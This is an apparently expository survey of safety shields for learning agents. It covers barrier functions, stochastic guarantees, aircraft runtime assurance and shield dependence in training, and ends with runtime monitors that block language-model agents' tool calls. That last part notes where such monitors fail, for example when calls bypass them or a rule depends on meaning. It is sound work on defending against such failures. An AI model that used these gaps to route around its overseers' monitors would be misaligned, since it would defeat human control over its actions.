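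Switching from no braking to full braking is abrupt. A control barrier function lets the shield, which control engineers call a safety filter, intervene gradually. It is a function h of the state that is zero or positive on the safe set and negative outside it. The filter allows an action only if

dh/dt ≥ −γh,

where dh/dt is the rate at which h changes and γ is a positive constant. Far from the boundary, h may fall quickly. As h approaches zero, the permitted rate of decrease also approaches zero. If the condition always holds, h at time t is at least h(0)e^(−γt), so it never becomes negative.

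For the car, h can be the distance left over after an emergency stop, h = d − v²/(2a). If the car brakes at a rate of b, the distance falls at rate v and the speed at rate b, so dh/dt = −v + vb/a. The barrier condition then becomes

b ≥ a(1 − γh/v).

The table gives the least braking that the filter requires at 20 m/s, with a = 8 m/s² and γ = 0.5 per second.

| Distance to the wall | h | Least braking |
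|---|---|---|
| 85 m | 60 m | none; the car may accelerate at up to 4 m/s² |
| 65 m | 40 m | 0 m/s² |
| 45 m | 20 m | 4 m/s² |
| 25 m | 0 m | 8 m/s² |

The filter never requires more than 8 m/s² of braking in the safe set, so the brakes can always provide it. If the agent proposes too little braking, the filter usually substitutes the closest permitted action.

If h is poorly chosen, meeting the condition can require harder braking than the car can manage. With h = d, the condition becomes v ≤ γd. If γ = 1, a car at 20 m/s may come as close as 20 metres to the wall, but from there it would have to brake at 20 m/s² to keep meeting the condition.

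### Disturbances with a known limit

All three methods can give an absolute guarantee if disturbances have a known limit. The program that builds the cells must include every transition a disturbance could cause, the backup controller must work under every disturbance, and the barrier condition must hold for the worst one. *Bounding Stochastic Safety* (Cosner, Culbertson and Ames, 2024) describes always assuming the worst case as typical of robust methods.

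Suppose a car's braking depends on the road surface. If the brakes always achieve a deceleration of at least 6 m/s², a car at 20 m/s needs up to 33 metres to stop. If ice can reduce the deceleration to 2 m/s², it needs up to 100 metres. If the deceleration has no lower bound above zero, no distance is guaranteed to be enough, and safety can be guaranteed only if the car stays parked. The proof is the same in each case, but the bound determines whether a guarantee is possible and, if so, whether it is useful.

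### Gaussian noise in a corridor

Engineers often model disturbances as Gaussian noise, the familiar bell curve. Large values are rare, but there is no largest one.

Suppose a robot walks along a corridor 1 metre wide and corrects its course ten times per second. At each step it aims for a sideways position, and noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 metres pushes it to one side. Its safest choice is always the centre line, from which it leaves the corridor only if the noise exceeds 0.5 metres, or five standard deviations. This happens about once in 1.7 million steps. Every other choice is riskier, so every state has a minimal risk above zero, and a shield that tolerates no risk would block every action.

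Even with the safest choices, the robot leaves the corridor after two days on average. If the standard deviation is 0.2 metres, it leaves with probability 0.012 at each step and 0.22 within 20 steps. *Robust Safety under Stochastic Uncertainty with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (Cosner, Culbertson and colleagues, 2023) notes more generally that a system with unbounded disturbances eventually leaves any bounded set with probability one.

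Real disturbances presumably have some limit, and a designer can truncate the Gaussian distribution to reflect this. If the noise never exceeds four standard deviations, or 0.4 metres, a robot that aims for the centre can't leave the corridor, so an absolute guarantee is possible. If the limit is six standard deviations, no such guarantee is possible. Designers can rarely determine the limit from data. If the noise is in fact Gaussian with no limit, it exceeds four standard deviations about once in 16,000 steps, and the guarantee doesn't cover those steps.

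### The dispute over probability one

The robot in the corridor can't react between corrections. In a continuous-time model, a controller reacts at every instant, and even Gaussian noise usually moves the robot only a very short distance in a very short time. A controller that pushes back hard enough near the wall might therefore keep the robot safe with probability one.

*Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems* (Clark, 2020) stated two theorems of this kind. One is about reciprocal barrier functions, such as 1/h, which grow without limit as the system approaches the boundary of the safe set. The other is about zero barrier functions, which fall to zero there, like h in the car example. This second theorem requires only that the expected rate of change of h be at least −h. It was attractive because the controller didn't seem to need unlimited force.

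Nishimura and Hoshino (2022), in *Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems With Quantitative Evaluation of Probability*, noticed that the second theorem contradicted another published result, and described a system that meets the theorem's condition but can still leave the safe set. Clark, who wrote the original theorems, and Fan (2023) then gave a very simple counterexample in *Almost-Sure Safety Guarantees of Stochastic Zero-Control Barrier Functions Do Not Hold*. An uncontrolled particle moves along a line in Brownian motion, the continuous-time counterpart of Gaussian noise. The safe set is x ≥ 0, and h(x) = x. The expected rate of change of the particle's position is zero, which is at least −h everywhere in the safe set, so the theorem implies that the particle never goes below zero. But a particle that starts at x = 1 goes below zero by time 1 with probability 0.32, and by time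 100 with probability 0.92.

The flawed proof divides time at the moments when h crosses a chosen level and shows that an inequality holds in each interval. The intervals cover all of time only if their lengths add up to infinity. But when Brownian motion reaches a level, it crosses that level infinitely often within an instant, so the crossing times all coincide and the proof doesn't cover any time after that instant.

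Clark's proof for reciprocal barrier functions used the same argument. So and colleagues found no counterexample to that theorem and proved it in a different way. From it they derived a corrected condition for h,

μ ≥ σ²/h − h²α(h),

where μ is the expected rate of change of h, σ is the strength of the noise in h, and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. Near the boundary, the last term vanishes and σ²/h grows without limit. With σ = 1, the controller has to push h upwards at a rate of about 100 when h is 0.01, and about 10,000 when h is 0.0001.

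An unlimited push is not enough either, because it must also grow fast enough near the boundary. With σ = 1, a push of 1/√h becomes infinite at the boundary, but the system still reaches it with positive probability. With a push of 1/h, that probability is zero. The threshold is a push of σ²/(2h), as So and colleagues show.

No motor can supply such forces, and digital controllers act in discrete steps. The valid theorem therefore can't guarantee safety with probability one for a robot whose noise persists at the edge of the safe set, which agrees with the corridor example. Five later papers cited by So and colleagues used the invalid theorem, so it is worth checking which barrier condition a published claim of safety "with probability one" relies on.

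### A chosen probability over a fixed number of steps

Where risk is unavoidable, a designer can limit it over a finite horizon. The 2023 paper by Cosner and colleagues does this with the average of h. If the expected value of h after each step is at least αh, with α between 0 and 1, and h never exceeds M, then the probability of leaving the safe set within K steps is at most

1 − (h(x₀)/M)α^K,

where x₀ is the starting state. This bound can be very loose. For the corridor with noise of 0.1 metres, let h be 0.25 − y², where y is the distance from the centre line. If the robot starts at the centre and always aims for it, the bound for 20 steps is 0.56, but the true risk is about one in 87,000.

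*Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions* (Mestres, Werner and colleagues, 2025) instead limits the probability of a bad step, by requiring the next value of h to be at least αh with probability at least 1 − δ. A run of H steps then stays safe with probability at least (1 − δ)^H. The steps don't have to be independent, because the condition holds in every safe state, however the robot got there. For a run of 20 steps, as in the drone flights, guaranteeing a 0.9 probability of safety requires a δ of about 0.0053.

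The distribution of the noise is usually unknown, so Mestres and colleagues give four ways to check the condition. Two of these use recorded disturbances, so their guarantees also hold only with a certain confidence. The team tested all four in a simulated corridor 1 metre wide with δ = 0.1.

| Method | Information about the noise | Noise at which no action qualifies | Time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
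| Markov | average of h, upper limit on h | 0.03 m | 3.5 ms |
| Cantelli | average and variance | 0.16 m | 3.8 ms |
| Hoeffding | 3,252 samples | 0.13 m | 3.9 ms |
| Scenario | 113 samples | 0.21 m | 80 ms |

The third column gives the smallest standard deviation at which the filter could find no permitted action. A filter with limited information about the noise needs a larger margin. The Cantelli method, for instance, requires a margin of three standard deviations when δ = 0.1 and almost 14 when δ = 0.0053, whereas 1.3 and 2.6 would be enough if the noise were known to be Gaussian.

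At δ = 0.1, the guaranteed probability of staying safe for 20 steps is again only 0.12, but far fewer of the 400 simulated runs per method failed than this bound allows.

Mestres and colleagues also tested the Hoeffding filter on a real four-legged robot crossing a sloping ramp, 3 metres long and 1 metre wide, covered with slippery plates. The filter used disturbances from 5,000 earlier steps on the ramp. The robot stayed inside the safe area on four of five runs with this filter, but consistently slid out with no filter or with one that ignored the noise. Five runs are enough to establish, with 95 per cent confidence, only that the Hoeffding filter's success rate is above 0.34.

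### FAITH and the meaning of 100 per cent

Barrier functions require a model of how a system moves, which is hard to write down for a humanoid robot with 29 joints. *FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) instead learns the filter from experience. One neural network estimates the worst harm that will follow an action if the robot then acts as safely as possible. A second network corrects the agent's proposed action. Its training penalises large corrections and predicted harm, with a weight λ on the harm. If no action is safe, the second network looks for the least harmful one.

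Zhang and colleagues first tested FAITH on a point that moves along a line with limited acceleration and must stay between −1 and 1. Among 4,096 random starts, 350 were so fast and so close to the edge that no controller could have prevented a violation. From all the others, both FAITH and a filter that used the exact barrier function for this system kept the point safe.

The two filters therefore have the same test record, but only the barrier function has a proof, which covers every start in the safe set. FAITH had no failures in about 3,750 starts, which gives 95 per cent confidence that it fails on fewer than 0.08 per cent of starts drawn in the same way. This result is little evidence of how it would perform on starts chosen to make it fail, or with a network trained with other settings. When Zhang and colleagues cut the maximum λ to a quarter of its value, the safety rate fell from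 100 to 0.01 per cent. They state that FAITH has no formal guarantee because of learning errors and the finite λ.

The wrong barrier function doesn't ensure safety. A filter that ignored the acceleration limit, as h = d does for the car, was safe for 99.95 per cent of these starts with a cautious setting and for none with a more permissive one.

The simulated humanoid had to walk without entering protected areas. With FAITH, it was safe in 99.95 per cent of 4,096 runs, compared with 80.37 per cent without a filter. When a push disturbed the robot at the start of each run, the safety rate was 85.45 per cent with FAITH and 84.52 per cent with the best barrier filter. Zhang and colleagues also demonstrated FAITH on a real humanoid. The robot regained its balance after a light push, and after a strong one it fell away from boxes that stood in for a person. They report no failure rates for the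 real robot.

### Runtime assurance in flight

Backup controllers have the longest record in real vehicles. Since 2014, F-16 jets have carried the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which rolls the wings level and pulls the aircraft up when it predicts a crash. Hobbs and colleagues describe a flight in May 2016 on which a student pilot lost consciousness in a turn at almost nine times the force of gravity. The jet fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds before the system recovered it. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) credits the system with saving 13 pilots in 12 aircraft. The system contains no machine learning, and the primary controller is a human pilot.

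Singletary and colleagues tested a more gradual system, Guardrails, on a modified F-16 in September 2024. Guardrails simulates a backup manoeuvre, a level 180-degree turn, and computes a safety margin h from it. It then blends the pilot's command with the backup's. The backup's share is e^(−βh), where β is a positive constant, so it is close to zero when the margin is large and rises to one at the boundary, where h is zero.

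In five flights, pilots completed 14 tests in which they deliberately tried to break limits on altitude, position and acceleration. In one test, the altitude stayed within its limits of 18,700 and 22,700 feet. In another, the measured acceleration went outside its limits of 0.2 and 4 g by fractions of a g. The proof that this cannot happen applies to a model in which acceleration follows commands smoothly, without overshooting, and there is no wind.

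These flights are good evidence that the method works on a fast aircraft with a hostile pilot, although 14 successes would be too few to establish a low failure rate even if the tests were a random sample. They are weaker evidence about learning agents, because a human flew every test. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) applied a related filter to a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, but only in a simulation of the same aircraft. Dunlap, Hamilton and colleagues demonstrated runtime assurance for such networks on real drones, enforcing limits on position and speed, in *Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection* (2024).

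## What shielding costs in reward, learning and computation

An agent can train behind a shield from the start, or train in a simulator without one and get the shield afterwards. Researchers disagree about which works better, and Könighofer and colleagues give arguments for both. A shield often reduces the number of attempts an agent needs to learn its task, especially when rewards are rare, because the agent spends more of its time in safe states. But it can slow learning, because experience of unsafe states can help an agent understand the task.

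Experiments support each view. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained agents in grid worlds, including one with an adversary that can catch the agent. An agent with a shield computed once before training quickly learned to reach its goal and kept clear of the adversary. The unshielded agent never found a good way to avoid capture, and its reward stayed low. These results are averages over five runs.

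*Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) trained agents to play Snake against an enemy snake, with rewards that encouraged them to cut the enemy off. The shielded agents did better during training. After 270,000 episodes, each agent played 1,000 games without a shield, and the one that had trained without a shield did better than all the others, including those that had received a reward of −100 for every action the shield blocked.

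These results are compatible, because the first describes agents with their shield on and the second describes agents that have lost it.

### What an agent learns behind a shield

Suppose a drone that flies at random crashes with probability 0.1 at each step, and the depot is 20 steps away. Only 12 per cent of its attempts last 20 steps, so most end before the drone could reach the depot. With a shield that prevents crashes, every attempt can last that long.

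A fixed shield and its environment together form a new MDP, so learning algorithms still converge to the best shielded policy, which may achieve less reward than the best policy without a shield. *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (2022) points out that an inaccurate shield can remove safe actions that the best policy uses. The convergence result doesn't bound how long learning takes.

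Even an agent that learns the correct values under a shield may act unsafely once the shield is removed. For example, on the map where all cells north of row B are safe, a post-shield could replace east with north whenever the drone proposes east in 3A. In the new MDP, proposing either action there leads to the same cells with the same probabilities and reward. An algorithm that learns the correct values therefore rates them equally, and the final policy may propose east every time. This is harmless while the shield is on, but without it the drone flies to 4A, where no action rules out a collision.

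Penalising each blocked proposal breaks the tie in favour of north. With a pre-shield, the drone can never try east in 3A, so a neural network has to estimate east's value there from data on other cells, where east may be an excellent move.

### Masking, replacement and projection

The way a shield changes actions also affects learning. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm et al., 2022) compared three methods for agents whose actions are numbers, such as the thrust of a motor. Suppose an agent can choose any value from −1 to 1, but only values from −0.2 to 0.2 are safe, and it proposes 0.5.

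- Replacement substitutes a safe action, here a random value between −0.2 and 0.2.
- Projection substitutes the closest safe action, 0.2.
- Masking shrinks the agent's whole range to fit the safe one, so 0.5 becomes 0.1.

The masking method needs a safe range with the same centre as the full range. If all values from −0.2 to 0.9 were safe, it would allow only those from −0.2 to 0.2. Masking is much simpler when the agent chooses from a short list of actions, because the shield only has to remove the unsafe ones.

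The researchers tested the three methods on two simulated tasks, balancing a pendulum and keeping a quadrotor hovering at a target. The quadrotor could move only in a vertical plane, and random disturbances of limited size pushed it. Its reward fell with distance from the target. They trained five learning algorithms on each task, with ten runs per configuration, and all three methods used the same set of safe states.

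None of the shielded agents broke the safety rule, while the unshielded ones still broke it after their learning had levelled off. On the quadrotor, replacement earned a higher average reward than the other two methods and intervened much less often. Shielded agents started with higher rewards than unshielded ones and converged about as fast or faster.

Projection may have done worse partly because it moves unsafe actions to the edge of the safe range, which often leaves fewer safe actions at the next step. After several unsafe proposals in a row, the agent may have almost no safe actions left. Small rounding errors can then make the shield's calculation fail, so the shield still needs a backup controller.

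Krasowski and colleagues also varied which action the algorithm records when the shield changes one. Recording the substitute, which credits the reward to the action actually taken, helped only when the shield used projection and hurt performance when it used replacement. The harm was clearest with PPO, which assumes that its current policy produced the actions it learns from, but a random substitute may be an action that this policy would almost never choose.

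For both replacement and projection, the best option was to record the agent's proposed action and subtract a constant penalty for each intervention. Agents trained this way earned more reward on average than unshielded ones. The comparison covers only two stabilisation tasks, where staying safe and earning reward largely coincide. The trade-off is harder for a car that has to reach its destination quickly, and Krasowski and colleagues warn that an overcautious shield could leave it standing at the roadside forever.

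### When agents come to depend on the shield

Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues trained 880 agents to find out which parts of a shielded training setup matter, removing or changing one part at a time (*Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance...*, 2022). They compared four designs of runtime assurance. Each design intervenes based on either a safe set fixed in advance or a simulation of a backup controller. It then either switches to the backup or makes the smallest correction that keeps the system safe.

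The agents had to balance a pendulum or dock a spacecraft in two or three dimensions. The spacecraft started 100 to 150 metres from its target and had to come within 20 metres at no more than 0.2 metres per second. The shield enforced a speed limit that fell as the spacecraft approached. Each configuration had ten training runs, and each final policy was tested in 100 attempts with the shield and 100 without. The table shows how often PPO-trained agents docked successfully when the shield simulated a backup controller and switched to it.

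| Task | Penalty for interventions | Docked with shield | Docked without shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two dimensions | No | 92% | 34% |
| Two dimensions | Yes | 73% | 46% |
| Three dimensions | No | 50% | 44% |
| Three dimensions | Yes | 89% | 92% |

Agents in the two-dimensional task clearly depended on the shield, even when training penalized interventions. Agents in the three-dimensional task did not depend on it when trained with the penalty. With the shield off, agents trained with and without the penalty balanced the pendulum equally well. Results also differed between runs of the same configuration, so Hamilton and colleagues conclude that dependence is partly due to chance.

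The design that worked best for training had a fixed safe set and switched to the backup. Hamilton and colleagues suggest that it helps because it intervenes only at the last moment, which gives the agent more varied experience. In the two-dimensional task, agents trained with this design and no penalty docked 85 per cent of the time with the shield and 83 per cent without it. Without the shield, however, they broke a speed limit on about 155 of the 230 steps in an average attempt. Agents trained with the penalty broke it on about one step in 700 without the shield, and docked 89 per cent of the time. Testing only whether an agent completes its task can therefore miss its dependence on the shield for safety.

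Recording the substitute action also gave poor results here. PPO agents trained this way with the best shield design never succeeded at two-dimensional docking. On the pendulum, they averaged 851 out of 1,000 with the shield and 307 without it, while all other PPO agents scored about 988. SAC, an algorithm that can learn from actions its current policy didn't choose, did not have this problem on the pendulum.

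Across all experiments, the most consistently successful agents had trained with no shield and a penalty for violations. Hamilton and colleagues conclude that a good reward matters more than safe exploration, and recommend a shield with a penalty where training must be safe. With PPO, however, adding a shield often gave better results than the penalty alone. When tested without a shield in the two-dimensional docking task, PPO agents trained with the penalty alone succeeded in 68 per cent of attempts, compared with 89 per cent for those trained with both. The docking results are weaker evidence about SAC, because the rewards had been designed for PPO and SAC agents hardly ever docked in two dimensions in any configuration.

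Hamilton and colleagues' attempts to reproduce earlier work give reason to be cautious about reported gains in learning speed. Some studies of safe learning methods had given only the safe agents easier starting positions, tuned only the safe methods, or made the other agents learn to recover from crashes. Once Hamilton and colleagues corrected for this, almost all the claimed improvements disappeared.

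### Training a drone with the filter on

Removing a shield had an even larger effect in *Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024). A simulated Crazyflie, a small quadrotor, had to fly a figure of eight in five seconds, with limits on its position, speed and tilt. The position limits were 5 per cent tighter than the figure, so a drone that followed it perfectly would break them. The highest possible return was 250.

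Some agents trained with a filter that corrected unsafe actions and ensured that each attempt began in a safe state. For these agents, a penalty reduced the reward by the squared size of each correction, multiplied by a weight between 0.1 and 100. Other agents trained without the filter, some with a penalty for violations and some without. Each setup had five training runs, and the evaluation tested the final policies on flights from 100 starting states.

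| Training | Return with filter | Return without filter | Training steps with a violation | Time per training step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200 | 222 | 82.8% | 2.3 ms |
| No filter, penalty 0.1 | 210 | 222 | 67.0% | 2.8 ms |
| Filter, weight 0.1 | 213 | 11 | 0.23% | 14.6 ms |
| Filter, weight 1 | 214 | 31 | 0.22% | 11.6 ms |
| Filter, weight 10 | 211 | 211 | 0.22% | 13.5 ms |
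| Filter, weight 100 | 202 | 202 | 0.22% | 12.6 ms |

With a weight of 1, the agent did best with the filter and was nearly useless without it. A weight of 10 cost only about 3 points and preserved the return when the filter was removed, although results then varied widely. But every agent in the table broke the limits when it flew without the filter, so a high return is no reason to switch it off. (The few violations during filtered training occurred because the researchers had softened the limits to keep the filter's calculation solvable.)

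The gain in final reward was small. With the filter on, the best filtered agent beat the best unfiltered one by 4 points, while the standard deviation for each was about 14. The clearer benefits were safety during training and faster learning per step. The filtered agent passed a return of 200 in 40% as many steps as the agent with neither filter nor penalty, but each step took about five times as long, so it needed roughly twice the computing time to reach that return.

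Computing time matters less when the steps are slow. For tests on a real Crazyflie drone, the team trained agents in a more detailed simulator, where the filter added only 14 per cent to the time per step. Over five real flights, the agent trained with the filter averaged 316 out of 375. Agents trained without the filter averaged 264 with no penalty and 312 with a penalty. Saving steps would matter even more when training on a real drone, where every attempt takes time and a crash can end the training.

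If an agent must eventually work without a shield, its designer can phase the shield out. Carr and colleagues apply the shield with a probability that falls over time, so the agent gradually starts to incur penalties for actions the shield would have blocked. They argue that an agent that loses its shield all at once still relies on it too much. They also suggest that a policy without a shield may be easier to verify. However, phasing out the shield exposes the agent to danger again, which is acceptable in a simulator but may not be on a real vehicle.

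### Training without the assurance layer

Removing the shield from training altogether can also make the agent worse at its task. *Learning When to Act* (Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that chooses a control action and how long to hold it before the next update. Longer intervals save communication and computing, but the system can become unstable during them. The shield predicts the next state and, if that state looks unsafe, switches to a backup controller with the shortest interval.

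| System | Average interval with shield | Average interval without shield |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 0.385 s | 0.266 s |
| Pole on a cart | 0.308 s | 0.167 s |
| Quadrotor in a vertical plane | 0.281 s | 0.222 s |

The agents without a shield also strayed further from the target. The measure of sideways deviation roughly doubled for the cart and tripled for the quadrotor. Without the shield, a quadrotor that could move in three dimensions showed hardly any change in the interval, but the measure of tilt about doubled.

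These agents trained without the shield from the start, so the results don't measure dependence on it. The researchers also removed the penalty for interventions, which may explain part of the loss. Another comparison kept the safety check but used it only to set a penalty. On the three simpler systems, this shortened the intervals by 21 to 52 per cent compared with the shield, and violation rates reached 35 per cent. On the three-dimensional quadrotor, with a different learning algorithm, the penalty worked as well as the shield, with no violations. The benefit of a hard override therefore seems to depend on the system and the algorithm.

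### How large a model a shield can handle

The number of states grows exponentially with the number of features, so ten more yes-or-no features multiply it by 1,024. A table with one byte per joint position takes 2.2 gigabytes for six drones on a 6-by-6 map and 2.8 terabytes for eight.

Computation time depends on more than the number of states. The partially observable maze has only 101 states, but computation without dividing the maze took about ten minutes, far longer than for the fully observable grid worlds.

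Dropping features that don't affect safety can reduce computation the most, as leaving out the dots did in Pac-Man. A feature can be dropped without reducing safety if it affects neither which states are bad nor how the remaining features change. For example, a drone's battery level doesn't affect collisions in a model where the motors always work, but it does in one where an empty battery makes the drone fall.

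A shield can also look only a few steps ahead and do its calculations while the agent runs. Suppose two drones can each move by at most one cell per step, including diagonally. Within five steps, each can reach at most 121 cells, so the shield has to consider at most 14,641 joint positions. A full model of a 1,000 by 1,000 cell map would have 10¹² joint positions. However, the shield can miss dangers beyond its horizon, as happened when the ghosts surrounded Pac-Man.

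A short look-ahead can still support an absolute guarantee if it ends in a state from which a backup controller can take over permanently. The filter of Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues works this way in simulation, looking ahead 20 steps, or 0.4 seconds.

For continuous systems, Krasowski and colleagues report that Hamilton–Jacobi–Isaacs reachability, a standard method of computing the full safe set, becomes infeasible with more than four state variables. Another method encloses all reachable states in simple geometric shapes. For most such shapes, its running time grows only polynomially with the number of variables, but the shapes can include states the system would never reach, which makes the shield stricter. The computation needed for each decision also depends on the shielding method. With 5,000 possible actions, masking may require 5,000 safety checks, while a shield with a backup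 controller checks only the proposed action.

Splitting the problem among agents also saves computation. Six drones form 15 pairs, and modelling each pair separately gives 1,296 joint positions per pair, or 19,440 in total, instead of 2.2 billion for all six drones together. But the separate shields can conflict. If a drone in a corridor has another drone on each side, one shield may allow it to move only east and the other only west. The drones then need a fallback or a way to coordinate. Könighofer and colleagues note that most verification problems are undecidable when control is distributed among several agents, although researchers have built both centralised and decentralised shields for particular cases.

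### How the costs differ between guarantees

Large models, misplaced credit and dependence on the shield affect both absolute and probabilistic shields. For instance, the Snake agents trained with a probabilistic shield, while the filters for the spacecraft and the Crazyflie were designed to prevent every violation.

Only absolute shields must block every route that carries any risk in the model, however small, and this lowered the final reward in the windy-drone demonstration. For a model of the same size, they take less computation than probabilistic shields, because the safety game needs no probabilities and its solution applies to runs of any length.

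A probabilistic shield with a 20-step horizon has to update the risk of every state up to 20 times, and someone has to estimate the probabilities first. If its designer adjusts the risk limit during training, the convergence result doesn't apply until the adjustments stop. To bound risk over the whole run, the shield must also track past choices or a risk budget. Shields that track long histories take longer to make each decision, and with a budget, the agent also has to learn how to divide its risk.

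## Language-model agents that act through software tools

A language-model agent is a large language model, such as GPT-5, with access to software tools. To refund a customer, it writes the name of the refund tool, the order number and the payment method, and a program carries out the call. Nobody has a model of every reply the agent might get from customers, colleagues and web pages, let alone of how probable each reply is. Designers therefore can't compute a winning region or V_min for an agent that does office work.

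Shields and runtime monitors can control what a language-model agent does. Apart from the text it writes to users, the agent affects the world only through its tool calls, and a monitor between the agent and the tools can block a call before it runs.

### A refund rule as an automaton

Suppose a shop forbids refunds until the agent has verified the customer's identity. A monitor can enforce this rule with two ordinary states and one bad state. The table gives the next state after each kind of call.

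| Current state | Identity check succeeds | Refund | Any other call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unverified | Verified | Bad state | Unverified |
| Verified | Verified | Verified | Verified |

The monitor starts in "Unverified" and blocks any call that would lead to the bad state. If the agent looks up an order and then proposes a refund, the monitor blocks the refund and stays in "Unverified". Once the agent's check of the customer's email address succeeds, the monitor allows the refund.

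This is a safety game that needs no model of the customer. Only a refund can lead to the bad state, and the monitor can always block a refund. Both ordinary states are therefore in the winning region, whatever customers and web pages do. The argument fails for rules with deadlines, such as "answer every emergency message within a minute", because blocking a call can then cause a violation.

Like any shield, the monitor works only if every refund passes through it and the information it receives is correct. If the identity check accepts the wrong person, the automaton still moves to "Verified".

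With only two states, the monitor would also let a verified customer collect a refund for someone else's order. A practical monitor has to store the customer's identity and compare it with the order's owner. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) studies automata with this kind of memory, including a separate counter for each payment recipient. With a daily cap of $500 per recipient, such a monitor allows a $300 transfer and then blocks a $250 transfer to the same person that day.

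Ray proves that, given reliable facts, a monitor of this kind can enforce exactly the safety properties whose permitted sequences its automaton can recognise. It never interferes with an agent that obeys the rule. It must decide on each call immediately, unlike the monitors that hold back a payment until the receipt arrives, so it can't enforce "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation".

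### Agent-C and its 100 per cent

Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, built a system called Agent-C to enforce such rules. Developers write them in a small language with operators such as "before" and "after". A rule can refer to the details of a call, the results of earlier calls and the contents of the company's database. For each call the model proposes, Agent-C does the following:

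1. It adds the call to the record of the session.
2. It translates the record and the rules into a logical formula.
3. It uses a solver, a program that tests whether a formula can be true, to check whether any continuation of the session would obey the rules.
4. If one exists, it lets the call through. Otherwise it discards the call and has the model generate another.

Agent-C can rewind an open model's output to just before the rejected call, but with commercial models it has to resubmit the whole prompt.

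Kamath and colleagues prove that if a session has obeyed the rules so far, it still obeys them after any call that Agent-C allows. They assume that no other process changes the database between the check and the call. If a warehouse ships an order during that time, for example, the agent may wrongly cancel it. The proof also excludes sessions that end in an error because the agent still had a duty to fulfil, such as closing a file it had opened.

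The tests used τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks in which a second language model plays the customer. They included 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks, plus 17 in each field where the customer asked for something the rules forbid. The table shows results for two commercial models from 2025, without and with Agent-C.

| Model and field | Obeyed the rules, ordinary tasks | Obeyed the rules and completed the task | Obeyed the rules, forbidden requests |
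|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail | 93.0% → 100% | 76.5% → 80.5% | 23.5% → 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0% → 100% | 42.0% → 43.5% | 47.1% → 100% |
| GPT-5, retail | 91.9% → 100% | 71.0% → 73.6% | 70.6% → 100% |
| GPT-5, airline | 71.3% → 100% | 38.0% → 42.8% | 78.4% → 100% |

The 100 per cent figure follows from the proof. Kamath and colleagues also report that no agent with Agent-C caused harm, but they count harm only where the agent broke the rules, so this result follows from the first. Both figures cover only rules about tool calls. The shop's written policy also forbids the agent to invent information or give subjective recommendations, and an agent could do either without calling a tool.

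The completion rates, which the proof doesn't cover, improved in all four cases, though by only 1.5 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the airline tasks.

### Contracts between agent and environment

Agent-C's solver rechecks the whole session at each call. In *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026) instead compile each rule into a finite automaton in advance, so checking a call takes only a few simple tests and one step of the automaton. They report that their system, ContrAgent, performs about as well on four benchmarks as language-model judges, classifiers and other guardrails, and takes far less time per call.

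Each rule in ContrAgent is a contract with an assumption and a guarantee. The assumption is what the environment must provide, such as valid information from the company's authorisation service. The guarantee is what the agent must do in return, such as keep refunds within the authorised limit. If the service fails, the monitor blocks the call and reports a failed assumption, not a violation by the agent. The operator then knows what to repair, but only if the failure shows up in something the monitor can observe.

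The same automaton can also check recorded sessions. For a safety property, this check agrees with the runtime check as long as the assumption held. For a rule such as "every complaint gets a reply", the contract stays undecided during the session and fails only if the session ends without a reply, when it is too late to block anything.

### Rules about meaning and later consequences

One of Ray's examples is an assistant that must never email personal information to a recipient who is not on an approved list. A monitor can check the recipient against the list, but whether the message contains personal information depends on its meaning. The same difficulty arises with rules about what a customer intends, or whether anyone will miss a deleted file next month. A classifier can score each call, and the monitor can block calls that score above a threshold. Lowering the threshold lets fewer violations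 through but blocks more harmless calls.

Ray sets the threshold by conformal prediction, using examples of known violations. To keep the probability of an unsafe session at or below δ, Ray limits the classifier's probability of missing a violation to at most δ/H at each of H calls. This bound holds on average over sessions and choices of examples, and it assumes that violations during use resemble the examples.

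Ray tested 23 classifiers on 132 short instructions, of which 35 were harmful. With a limit of 0.05 on missed violations, every classifier had to block everything. The small sample probably explains this. Each test used half of the data to set the threshold, which leaves at most 18 harmful examples, and the method needs at least 19 for a limit of 0.05, however good the classifier is. For a session of 20 calls with δ = 0.1, the limit per call is 0.005, which takes at least 199 examples. (Ray also describes a way to calibrate on whole sessions, which avoids dividing δ by the number of calls.)

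With a limit of 0.1, one of the better classifiers, based on the Gemma-2-9B model, missed 1 per cent of the harmful instructions but blocked 78 per cent of the harmless ones. Once a rule achieves the best trade-off between these two errors that its information allows, reducing both requires a more informative score.

*ProbGuard* (2025) describes a monitor that predicts violations several steps ahead. It groups the situations in recorded runs into a small number of states and estimates how often the agent moves from one to another. These estimates form a Markov chain, which is like an MDP without a choice of actions, because the probabilities already reflect how the agent chooses actions. The monitor uses the chain to calculate the probability of a later violation and intervenes when that probability is too high.

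Suppose a household robot is holding a metal bowl. In the records, it puts the bowl in the microwave with probability 0.3 and then switches the microwave on with probability 0.6. The risk is 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 while the robot is holding the bowl and 0.6 once the bowl is in the microwave. With a threshold of 0.1, the monitor intervenes at the first stage, and with a threshold of 0.5, only at the second. V_min would be zero at both stages, because the robot could always put the bowl somewhere else.

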